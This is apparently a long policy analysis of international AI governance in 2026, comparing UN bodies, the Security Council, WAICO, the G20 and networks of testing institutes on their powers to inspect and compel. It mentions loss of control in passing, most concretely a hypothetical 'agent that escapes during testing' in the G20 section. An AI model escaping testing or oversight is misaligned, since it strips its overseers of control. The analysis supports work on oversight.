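### The Assembly, the Council and the agencies

Each of the UN's 193 members has one vote in the General Assembly. The Assembly sets the UN's budget, decides how much each member must pay, and can create panels and committees. Outside the UN's own affairs, it can only make recommendations.

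Under Article 25 of the UN Charter, all 193 members agree to carry out the Security Council's decisions, although only 15 of them vote on them. The Council's strongest powers are in Chapter VII, which lets it order sanctions or authorise force once it finds a threat to the peace.

A Council decision needs nine votes and no veto from the five permanent members. The Council therefore has supranational authority over the other 188 member countries, but is intergovernmental for those five. A country that is party to a dispute must abstain when the Council votes on settling it peacefully. This rule doesn't cover enforcement under Chapter VII, so the United States could veto an order to inspect American laboratories, and China could do the same for Chinese ones. Abolishing the veto would require a Charter amendment, which all five permanent members would have to ratify.

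UN agencies are separate organisations with their own treaties, members and budgets. Most of them advise and set standards. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), for example, coordinates radio frequencies and writes technical standards. UNESCO, the UN's educational and scientific agency, adopted a recommendation on the ethics of AI in 2021, but the United States is due to leave UNESCO at the end of December 2026. Only the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has much experience of inspecting things that governments would prefer to keep secret.

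### The Panel and the Dialogue

The UN General Assembly created two bodies for AI on 26 August 2025, without a vote. Its *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) sets out their mandates. One of them, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity and must disclose conflicts of interest. No more than two may share a nationality or affiliation. The Panel reviews existing research and publishes one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report a year, wording that closely follows the IPCC's motto.

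The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting of governments, companies, researchers and campaigners that lasts up to two days. Its co-chairs write a non-binding summary. The mandates of the Dialogue and the UN's scientific panel on AI both exclude military AI.

Of the six powers on the scale, the Panel and the Dialogue have only the lowest, the power to advise. The Panel cannot demand a company's data, and it depends on the UN's existing resources and voluntary donations. The Dialogue will come closest to making rules in 2027, when its co-chairs are to seek "common understandings" among governments on the priorities for AI governance. In the session that opens in September 2027, the Assembly may decide whether to continue both bodies.

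The United States opposed even these modest bodies. In February 2026 it demanded a vote on the Panel's members, and the Assembly appointed them by 117 votes to 2, with only Paraguay joining the United States. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* records the American complaint of a "significant overreach". The Inquirer quotes an American delegate who refused to "cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian governments might influence. The Assembly could easily outvote the United States because this decision required nothing of American companies.

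The first Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. More than 3,000 people attended, including delegations from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, report that the United States took part at working level, through a White House adviser. They also report that in the written consultations beforehand, governments were the only group to put help with building AI capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. An authority run by a majority of the Assembly might therefore put more weight on sharing AI than on restraining it.

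In its first report, presented in Geneva, the Panel estimated that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has about 15%. The Panel also warned that by the time the evidence on a risk is clear, it may be too late to act. Yet its co-chairs, the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, declined to recommend any policies because they thought doing so would politicise the Panel's evidence.

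### The Call of 21 September 2026

In September, leaders of several governments, led by Norway and Finland, called for stronger measures on the eve of the Assembly's annual gathering of world leaders. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) makes three requests. Companies should accept mandatory testing before release and give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. Governments should coordinate their standards and share reports of serious incidents. UN members should "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification, and convene states when AI crosses certain capability thresholds.

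The first signatories came from 20 countries and the European Commission.

| Region | First signatories |
|---|---|
| Nordic and Baltic countries | Jonas Gahr Støre (Norway), Alexander Stubb and Petteri Orpo (Finland), Mette Frederiksen (Denmark), Kristrún Frostadóttir (Iceland), Kristen Michal (Estonia), Edgars Rinkēvičs (Latvia) |
| Rest of Europe | Friedrich Merz (Germany), Micheál Martin (Ireland), Rob Jetten (Netherlands), Pedro Sánchez (Spain), Maia Sandu (Moldova), Ursula von der Leyen (European Commission) |
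| Asia, the Middle East and Australia | Lawrence Wong (Singapore), Kassym-Jomart Tokayev (Kazakhstan), Hakan Fidan (Türkiye), Abdullatif bin Rashid Al Zayani (Bahrain), Abdullah bin Zayed Al Nahyan (United Arab Emirates), Anthony Albanese (Australia) |
| Africa and North America | William Ruto (Kenya), Cyril Ramaphosa (South Africa), Mark Carney (Canada) |

The United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India did not sign the Call, as Stanciuc (2026) notes in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. Russia did not sign either, so the Call began without any of the Security Council's permanent members. The signatories with the most leverage over frontier developers were the European Commission, which can fine them, and the Netherlands, which licenses exports of ASML's chipmaking machines.

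| Power | What the Call proposes for the institution |
|---|---|
| To advise | It would bring states together when a capability threshold is crossed |
| To set standards | Yes |
| To inspect | It would "enable verification", but the Call does not say who would inspect or whether a country could refuse |
| To license or forbid | No |
| To punish | No |
| To own or run the technology | No |

The Call would make testing mandatory for companies, but the institution it requests from the UN would have no power to stop a company that skipped the tests or released a model that failed them. National governments would have to do that.

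The duty to convene states is useful because, if governments agree on a threshold in advance, they do not have to argue during a crisis about whether it is serious enough for a meeting. But somebody would need access to unreleased models to know when one had crossed the threshold.

### Trump's speech and the Security Council briefing

On 22 September, Guterres told the Assembly that the countries leading in AI must share information about new safety risks, and he called for a multilateral framework to manage those risks (Xinhua, *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI*, 2026). Later that day, Trump said the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI (Kovac, *Trump rejects AI regulation, citing parallels with climate change in UN address*, 2026). He compared people who warn about AI to those who warn about climate change, which he does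 not believe in. He did promise to watch AI closely through the US Department of Justice.

A day later, the heads of two leading American developers asked the Security Council for international cooperation. France convened the meeting, which *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes as the Council's first specifically about the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. The Council had already held formal meetings on AI in July 2023 and December 2024 (Security Council Report, *September 2025 Monthly Forecast*, 2025). *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Moonshot were also invited, but neither was among the four outside speakers.

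Sam Altman told the Council that decisions about AI could not be left to "labs in San Francisco alone", according to Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026). Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) lists what each speaker wanted:

- Altman asked for common standards for measuring capabilities and risks, fast incident reporting, and secure channels for sharing warnings.
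- Dario Amodei proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also wanted systems that would let states test frontier models and verify each other's commitments.
- Bengio asked for a shared definition of an AI incident, a common way to report one, and agreements to promote AI that is safe by design.
- Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, suggested requiring companies to share full records of what their agents do. He also wanted wider use of open-source AI, so that a few companies and countries would not control the technology.

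In 2023 Altman and his co-founders wanted an authority that could restrict deployment. In 2026 Altman and Amodei asked only for standards, verification and reporting. Bengio went further and called for licensing. He also rejected the companies' claim that competition prevents them from slowing down: "They've told us they would slow down if they could. They can."

The Council's members were divided. France wanted countries to write common rules within the UN, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language report. Michael Kratsios, speaking for the United States, said that rapid progress was no reason to pause. Russia's delegate wanted each state to set its own controls and any dialogue to proceed by consensus. China's ambassador called for solidarity and for equal attention to development and security, but did not commit China to any particular rule. At least two of the five countries with a veto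 were therefore against binding limits.

### An inspectorate under Chapter VII

On paper, the Security Council could create an AI inspectorate faster than governments could negotiate any treaty:

1. The Council determines, under Article 39 of the Charter, that uncontrolled development of frontier AI is a threat to the peace.
2. It sets up an inspectorate as one of its own subsidiary bodies.
3. It orders every country to declare its large data centres and admit the inspectors.
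4. If a country refuses, it imposes sanctions or authorises force.

A Security Council order on AI would not need ratification by any parliament, and it would override any conflicting treaty. The Council has made rules for the whole world before. In 2001, 17 days after the September 11 attacks, it ordered all states to make financing terrorism a crime. In 2004 it ordered them to pass laws to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists. Both votes were unanimous. Some governments still objected that the Charter lets the Council respond to particular crises but not write general laws, and they would surely raise the same objection to an order on AI.

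The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Aware but Unwired* finds that the Security Council has hardly worked out when AI would count as a threat under Article 39 of the UN Charter, and that its permanent members do not agree enough to create a dedicated body. The Center recommends using existing tools instead, such as regular briefings on AI and expert panels that monitor violations involving technology.

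The best precedent for a Council inspectorate is the inspection of Iraq. In April 1991, after an American-led coalition drove Iraqi forces out of Kuwait, the Council ordered Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. The IAEA handled the nuclear work, and a new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), handled the rest. Inspectors could go anywhere without notice, remove documents and fly their own aircraft over the country.

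Iraq resisted from the start. In June 1991 soldiers fired warning shots at inspectors who were photographing trucks loaded with uranium-enrichment equipment. That September, Iraq kept a team surrounded in a Baghdad car park for four days because the inspectors would not hand back papers they had found on its nuclear weapons programme. The inspections still achieved a great deal. UNSCOM supervised the destruction of 48 missiles and about 690 tonnes of chemical agents, though it needed until 1995 to make Iraq admit that it had produced biological weapons.

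Sanctions gave the inspectors their leverage. Iraq could not sell its oil freely until the Council agreed that it had disarmed, and any permanent member could veto that decision, so the veto, which usually hinders enforcement, supported it here. But ordinary Iraqis suffered badly under the sanctions, and by the late 1990s France, Russia and China wanted to ease them. Iraq stopped cooperating in 1998, and the inspectors left shortly before the United States and Britain bombed the country that December.

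News emerged in early 1999 that American intelligence had used UNSCOM's work as cover for spying on the Iraqi government. Many of the inspectors were on loan from national governments, as the first AI inspectors probably would be, and a rival would value a frontier laboratory's secrets far more than anything in Iraq's files. In 2002 and 2003, a second team of inspectors found no stocks of forbidden weapons. Iraq had destroyed most of them in 1991 without keeping proper records, so it could not prove that they were gone, and the United States invaded anyway. A government that deleted a forbidden model would find it even harder to prove that no copy survived.

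Iraq accepted the inspectors because it had just lost a war and no permanent member was willing to protect it. Neither condition is likely to apply to the United States or China. Chapter VII could still be useful against other countries. If the United States and China agreed on limits for frontier AI, the Security Council could make those limits binding on every other country within days, as long as Britain, France and Russia did not object. In 2015 it endorsed the Iran nuclear deal six days after the negotiators finished. But the Council could not do this for AI until the United States and China had reached an agreement.

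### The IAEA as a host or a template

If the IAEA took on AI inspection, it would bring about 2,500 employees, safeguards agreements with more than 180 countries, and decades of experience protecting confidential information.

The main obstacle for the IAEA is its Statute, which defines the agency's purpose as promoting atomic energy and keeping it out of military use. The clause that authorizes NPT inspections covers "any bilateral or multilateral arrangement" whose parties ask for safeguards, so a lawyer might argue that it extends to an AI treaty. But the International Court of Justice took a narrow view of the World Health Organization's mandate in 1996. Members would almost certainly have to amend the Statute, and they still have not ratified the modest amendment of 1999.

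Only some of the IAEA inspectors' skills would carry over to AI. They know how to count items, seal equipment, compare records and negotiate access to buildings, which would help with a register of chips. But because they do not know how to test whether a model could help someone make a virus, the agency would have to recruit people who do, in competition with companies that pay far more. The IAEA could more easily train a new agency's first inspectors and lend it some experienced managers than do this work itself.

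The remaining option is to copy the IAEA's form, which most people who call for "an IAEA for AI" seem to have in mind. A new agency would have its own treaty, a board with seats for the most advanced countries, inspection agreements with each member, and a programme of technical help. The help would matter a good deal, since countries without nuclear weapons accepted inspections under the NPT partly in return for access to peaceful nuclear technology. An AI agency could offer computing power, training and access to models, which most governments asked for before the Geneva Dialogue.

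But the nuclear bargain placed its heaviest demands on countries that did not have the bomb. An AI agency would have to inspect the two leading countries, which already have the technology it would offer. It could give each of them only reliable information about the other. Its founders should also change the IAEA's final step, which is to report violations to the Security Council, where an accused great power could veto any response. The agency could instead report to a group of countries that had promised in advance to withhold chips from violators or close their markets to them.

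### The choice of the next Secretary-General

Guterres has pressed for UN action on AI since 2023, and his term ends on 31 December 2026. The Security Council has to recommend a successor, and any permanent member can veto a candidate. By 4 December it had held ten informal polls without agreeing on one, according to ABC News' *UN still hasn't agreed on its next secretary-general* (2026). Rebeca Grynspan of Costa Rica, who leads the UN's trade body, had the support of 11 of the 15 members, but two permanent members opposed her. Lana Nusseibeh of the United Arab Emirates had eight supporters, and one permanent member opposed her. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, had seven, and three permanent members opposed him. The American ambassador said the Council might need "contingency plans".

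*A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) describes the choice of the next Secretary-General as critical for AI governance. A Secretary-General can bring a threat to the Security Council's attention, proposes the members of the scientific Panel, and decides which causes to champion. Of the candidates, Grossi has the most experience of inspections. But the selection process limits how much the choice can change, because Washington and Beijing can each block a candidate, and someone neither wanted to block is unlikely to begin by demanding authority over both. A vacancy would be worse for AI governance than any of the candidates, because a caretaker would have little influence over the second Dialogue, due in New York in May 2027.

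A determined Secretary-General could still build a modest form of inspection without the Council. Since 1987 the Secretary-General has been able to investigate reported chemical or biological attacks at any member state's request, using a list of experts whom governments nominate. In 2013 such a team confirmed the use of sarin in Syria. The Assembly could authorise similar investigations of serious AI incidents. Had it already done so, Australia could have asked for a team after the break-in at Medicare. This would fall short of real powers, because the experts would have needed American permission to visit OpenAI, but a refusal would have been public.

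### The five tests

The UN's speed depends almost entirely on whether the permanent members of the Security Council agree. In August 1990 the Council condemned Iraq's invasion of Kuwait on the day it happened and imposed sanctions four days later. Disagreement delays the Council far more than its procedures do, although the Stimson Center remarks that many UN procedures date from "an era of telegrams".

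| Test | General Assembly, with the Panel and Dialogue | Security Council | A new agency modelled on the IAEA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who belongs | 193 countries, including the United States and China | 15 countries, whose decisions cover all 193 | Countries that sign its treaty, perhaps without one or both of the leaders |
| Whom it can bind | Nobody, outside the UN's own affairs | Every country except a permanent member that objects, and companies through their governments | Countries that sign, and companies through national law |
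| What it can inspect | Nothing; the Panel reviews existing research | Any site it orders a country to open, as in Iraq | Declared chips and data centres, and more if members agree |
| How it can compel | No penalties | Sanctions and force | Mild penalties, unless members promise chip or trade restrictions in advance |
| How fast it can decide | Months for a resolution, with one short Dialogue a year | Days if the permanent members agree; otherwise never | Years to set up, then weeks or months if its board votes by majority |

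## The World AI Cooperation Organization, the G20 and networks of national institutes

Outside the UN, governments took three looser approaches to AI in 2026. China and its partners signed a treaty creating a new organisation, Britain proposed an AI agreement for the G20 group of large economies, and several governments and companies promised in Paris to develop common tests for models. None has produced a body that can give orders to developers, but each could grow into something stronger.

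### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025, and representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), the Chinese foreign ministry's summary of the text, describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation headquartered in Shanghai. It follows the purposes of the UN Charter and aims to promote cooperation on AI and steer the technology in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from the RCC, a grouping of mostly post-Soviet communications authorities, lists WAICO's main functions as harmonising technical standards, making AI systems work together and supporting open-source AI.

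These functions fall under the two lowest of the six powers, advising and setting standards. The Chinese ministry's summary mentions no inspections, licences or sanctions. It also gives no details of WAICO's organs or voting rule, which would matter even for standards. If each country had one vote, the African and Asian members could outvote China, but if WAICO decided by consensus, China could block any standard its companies disliked.

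Twelve of the founders are Asian countries and ten are African, while the rest include Brazil, Venezuela, Cuba, Serbia, Belarus and Russia, according to Stan (2026), in *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*. Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam signed on 30 and 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). This brought the total to 37 signatories. None of them is in the EU, and only China has developers near the frontier.

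China presents WAICO as a service to poorer countries. Xi Jinping called it a response to the Global South, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Guterres attended the signing and said the next day that a handful of countries or companies could not govern AI. China's account fits what many governments want, since they put help with building AI capacity first in the consultations before the UN's Geneva Dialogue.

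Sceptics see WAICO as a Chinese bid for influence. Tanner and colleagues describe it as part of China's ambition to build an alternative structure for governing AI. In *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China*, written after the 2025 proposal, Outlook Business asked whether Beijing could turn its economic weight into lasting influence over the rules. Chan and Alden, of the London School of Economics, warn that rival systems led by China and the G7, a group of rich democracies, could split technical standards.

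But WAICO's members do not behave like a closed bloc. Kazakhstan signed the WAICO agreement in July, three weeks after joining Pax Silica, an American-led initiative to secure supplies of chips and rare earths. In September its president also signed the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models. A country that joins initiatives this freely has not taken China's side, but it may also have little reason to accept demanding obligations from WAICO.

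WAICO's modest functions limit it much less than the absence of the United States does. Members could amend the agreement to add inspections, but the inspectors would have no access to OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. China would open its own laboratories to inspection without learning anything about those of its main rival. It could restrain its companies more easily through domestic law, without showing their secrets to 36 other governments.

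WAICO's support for open-source AI also conflicts with strict control. Open models help countries that cannot afford to train their own, which is a large part of the organisation's appeal. But nobody can recall a published model. An organisation that promoted open models and also licensed dangerous ones would therefore have to decide before release which ones to keep closed, and its poorer members might resist any limit.

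WAICO could still become useful if the United States and China reached an agreement first. It could inspect Chinese developers while a Western body inspected American ones, and each could check the other's findings, much as the IAEA checks Euratom's. This would require China to let inspectors from other member countries examine its best models, and Washington to trust what they reported. If the two bodies wrote separate standards without checking each other, developers could choose whichever standards were easier to meet.

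### The G20

The G20 brings the United States and China together in a much smaller group than the UN. Its members are 19 countries, the EU and the African Union. Finance ministers began meeting in 1999, and national leaders have met since the financial crisis of 2008. The G20 has no permanent staff, and the country holding the yearly presidency organises the work. Because there is no founding treaty, members have no legal right to attend. In November 2025 Trump said that South Africa would not be invited to the 2026 summit in Miami.

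The United States used its presidency to keep the G20 from creating new institutions for AI. The Next Web's *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* (2026) reported this aim before ministers met in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, and noted that the G20 works by consensus and cannot compel anyone. In their statement of 2 September, reproduced by the G20 (2026), the ministers asked each country to write its own rules for new technologies and to "preserve national sovereignty", but also allowed for "engagement in international discussions".

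The ministers also agreed on the "Carolina Principles", under which governments should rely on existing industry regulators where they can and write new rules only for problems that existing rules cannot address. This approach works for a faulty medical device, which already has a regulator, but less well for an agent that escapes during testing, because no traditional industry regulator covers the training of frontier models. The ministers affirmed that "consumers will determine which AI models best meet their needs", but consumers have no say over a model that a company uses only internally.

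Every G20 member, including China and Russia, backed the principles, according to TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators* (2026). But such general language was easy to agree to. Less than three weeks later, Germany, Canada, Australia and Türkiye signed the Call, so they evidently did not think the G20 text ruled out a new international institution.

### The Manchester Compact

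Britain takes over the G20 presidency in 2027, and Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants to use it for an agreement on AI safety. In September Burnham presented Britain as an "honest broker" with good ties to the EU, the United States and China, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham wants the UK to use its G20 presidency*. On 30 November he told a parliamentary committee that AI might soon improve itself with little or no human involvement. UK Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out the four guardrails of his proposed "Manchester Compact":

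1. AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
2. Developers tell governments and the public what they know about the risks, and report incidents quickly.
3. Independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks.
4. AI serves the public good, for example in science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

The third guardrail comes closest to a real power. The compact would provide for inspection if "can check" meant a legal right to examine unreleased models, but little would change if it meant that companies might invite experts in. The first guardrail would be even more demanding if governments enforced it, because a developer that could not show it had control of a model would have to stop, but Burnham has not proposed an authority that could order this.

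In *How the UK should push for safer AI*, an article for the think tank Chatham House, Krasodomski (2026) argues that Britain can lead on guardrails against loss of control but needs the support of the United States and China. The G20 usually decides by consensus, so either country could block an agreement there. The group made an exception in November 2025, when members adopted the Johannesburg declaration without American support (Atlantic Council, *The G20 is moving forward on global AI governance*). Doing the same for frontier AI would be of little use, because it would leave out the country with the most frontier developers.

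Britain therefore has to persuade Washington to accept commitments it avoided in September. Stanciuc reports that Trump has acknowledged some of AI's risks but called warnings of existential danger a "HOAX". The "minimum guardrails" that Trump and Xi discussed in Shenzhen are a possible starting point. A compact that only repeated their language would be easy to sign but add little. Incident reporting with fixed deadlines would be more valuable, and the two governments have already accepted a warning channel in principle.

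Britain's AI Security Institute is due to publish proposed international standards before the Miami summit in December. Burnham has offered the institute's expertise to other countries and asked companies to work with it on independent evaluations. The institute gives the plan a technical staff that the G20 lacks, though that staff would work for one government.

The G20 has turned a political agreement into a lasting institution before. Chatham House (2026) notes that the financial crisis of 2007–08 led to the Financial Stability Board and new international rules for banks. G20 leaders set up the Board in 2009, and it has a small secretariat in Basel. Its charter creates no legal obligations, but each year the Board names the banks whose failure could endanger the world economy, and national regulators require those banks to hold more capital.

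An AI board could work the same way. It would name the frontier developers, and national regulators would require them to take stricter tests. In 2023 the political scientist Ian Bremmer and Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, proposed a similar board for AI in *Foreign Affairs*. Governments could set one up faster than a treaty organisation, but it would depend on national laws, and the United States has no federal law that would force a named developer to take the tests. Governments created the Financial Stability Board after a crisis that had already cost them a great deal of money, and Chatham House expects that rapid progress on governing AI may likewise have to wait for a disaster.

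### The Paris declaration

On 9 November 2026, governments, companies and civil society groups signed a declaration in Paris on AI safety and security. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists the first signatories.

| Group | First signatories |
|---|---|
| Governments | Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands, Norway |
| Companies | OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Hugging Face, Cohere, Black Forest Labs, Synthesia, Sakana AI, Domyn |
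| Civil society and research | LawZero, SaferAI, AI Safety Connect, Ifri |

France was the only one of the six governments that had not signed the Call in September. OpenAI and Anthropic were the most important additions, but Google, Meta, xAI and all the Chinese developers were missing. The United States, China and Britain did not sign either, though the list remains open.

The signatories promised to establish a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. The framework is to cover loss of control and misuse for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They also agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public collection of testing tools. They described progress on incident reporting as urgent.

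None of this is legally binding. The signatories committed to "strict compliance" with safety standards, but national authorities set or recognise those standards, so OpenAI's promise gives no new authority power over it. In France, Finland and the Netherlands, the AI Act already imposes binding duties on the same companies. The declaration could add most in countries with no such law, by giving their governments access to methods and results they could not produce themselves.

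### The network of national institutes

The Paris signatories want to build partly on an existing network of government testing bodies. Britain founded the first AI safety institute in 2023, and the United States and other countries soon followed. In November 2024 the institutes and their counterparts formed a network, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its founding members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. China has its own association for AI safety outside the network.

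The institutes test AI models, which the G20 and WAICO can so far only discuss. In late 2024 the British and American institutes jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release. Members of the network have also run the same tests on the same models to learn how much differences in method affect the results. An authority would need such comparisons, because without them a company could dispute a bad result by pointing to a better one from another country.

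The main weakness is access, because a company could refuse to share the model that most needs testing. Tanner and colleagues report that the American institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI. In June 2026 Trump also ordered a voluntary scheme under which developers give the government up to 30 days of access before release. The order expressly rules out compulsory licensing, and it is unclear whether the scheme will connect to the institute's tests.

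The network could also face a competitor. In July a Chinese government research academy launched an initiative in Geneva that invites organisations worldwide to pool their tools for evaluating models. Technical cooperation between the two groups might be easier than a treaty, since both could test the same open model without revealing any company's secrets. If they don't cooperate, the United States and China might not recognise each other's certificates.

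### From shared testing to an inspectorate

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) shows how a network of national officials can put pressure on governments without a treaty. The G7 founded it in Paris in 1989 to fight money laundering. It has about 40 members, including the United States and China. More than 200 countries and territories have committed to its standards through it or its regional partners.

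Experts from other countries visit a country, check its laws and judge whether its authorities enforce them. If serious weaknesses remain, the FATF can put the country on a public "grey list" and give it a plan of reforms. A "black list" is for the worst cases, such as North Korea, against which the FATF asks its members to take countermeasures. Banks elsewhere become more careful with customers from listed countries, which makes trade and borrowing more expensive. Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated in a 2021 International Monetary Fund paper that grey-listing reduced capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of a country's GDP.

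Pakistan was on the grey list from 2018 to 2022 and had to complete 34 tasks to leave it. The FATF could not change Pakistani law itself, but the consequences of staying on the list gave the government a strong reason to do so.

The institutes could follow the same path in four steps:

1. They agree on common tests and on the access that testers need.
2. Each government makes that access compulsory for its own developers.
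3. Experts from other members check whether the national institute gets the access and does the tests well.
4. The network lists countries that fall short, and members restrict sales of chips and cloud computing to them.

The third step could go beyond reading laws. Members could send every institute the same model with a deliberately hidden danger and see which institutes found it. Medical laboratories already check their accuracy similarly, by analysing samples whose contents the organisers know. This would create a body that inspects national inspectors, like the scheme Trager and colleagues proposed, but built from existing staff. If governments later wanted international teams inside AI laboratories, the experts would already have worked together.

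The second step is the hardest, because it requires laws that the American government does not want. The fourth step would also work poorly against a leading power. In 2016 the FATF found that the United States failed its standard on identifying the real owners of companies, but did not list the country. Congress passed a law to fix this that took effect in 2024, but the Treasury exempted American companies from it in March 2025. The dollar's importance makes other countries fear an FATF listing and protects the United States from one. American chips and models would have the same effect in an AI network.

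Listing is also slow. The FATF usually gives a country at least a year to improve before listing it, and a frontier training run may take only four months. A list could push governments to build competent regulators, but those regulators would have to stop a dangerous run themselves.

### The five tests

The G20 includes both leading powers, while WAICO and the network of national institutes each include only one. The Paris declaration adds companies and common methods to the network but does not provide for compulsory access.

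| Test | WAICO | G20, with a Manchester Compact | Institutes' network, with the Paris declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who belongs | 37 signatories by the end of July 2026, including China but not the United States | 19 countries, the EU and the African Union, including both leaders | The network includes the United States but not China; neither government signed the declaration |
| Whom it can bind | No companies; members on matters they agree to | Nobody; governments could turn its commitments into national law | Nobody; governments could make testing compulsory at home |
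| What it can inspect | No announced inspection powers | Nothing itself; independent experts might gain access under the compact | Models that developers provide, and possibly national regulators through peer review |
| How it can compel | No announced penalties | Political pressure, and stricter national rules if it founded an AI board | Public criticism now; a list backed by chip and cloud restrictions if members agreed |
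| How fast it can decide | About a year from proposal to signature; emergency procedures unknown | One leaders' summit in a normal year, with consensus needed | Weeks for a test, but probably more than a year for a listing |
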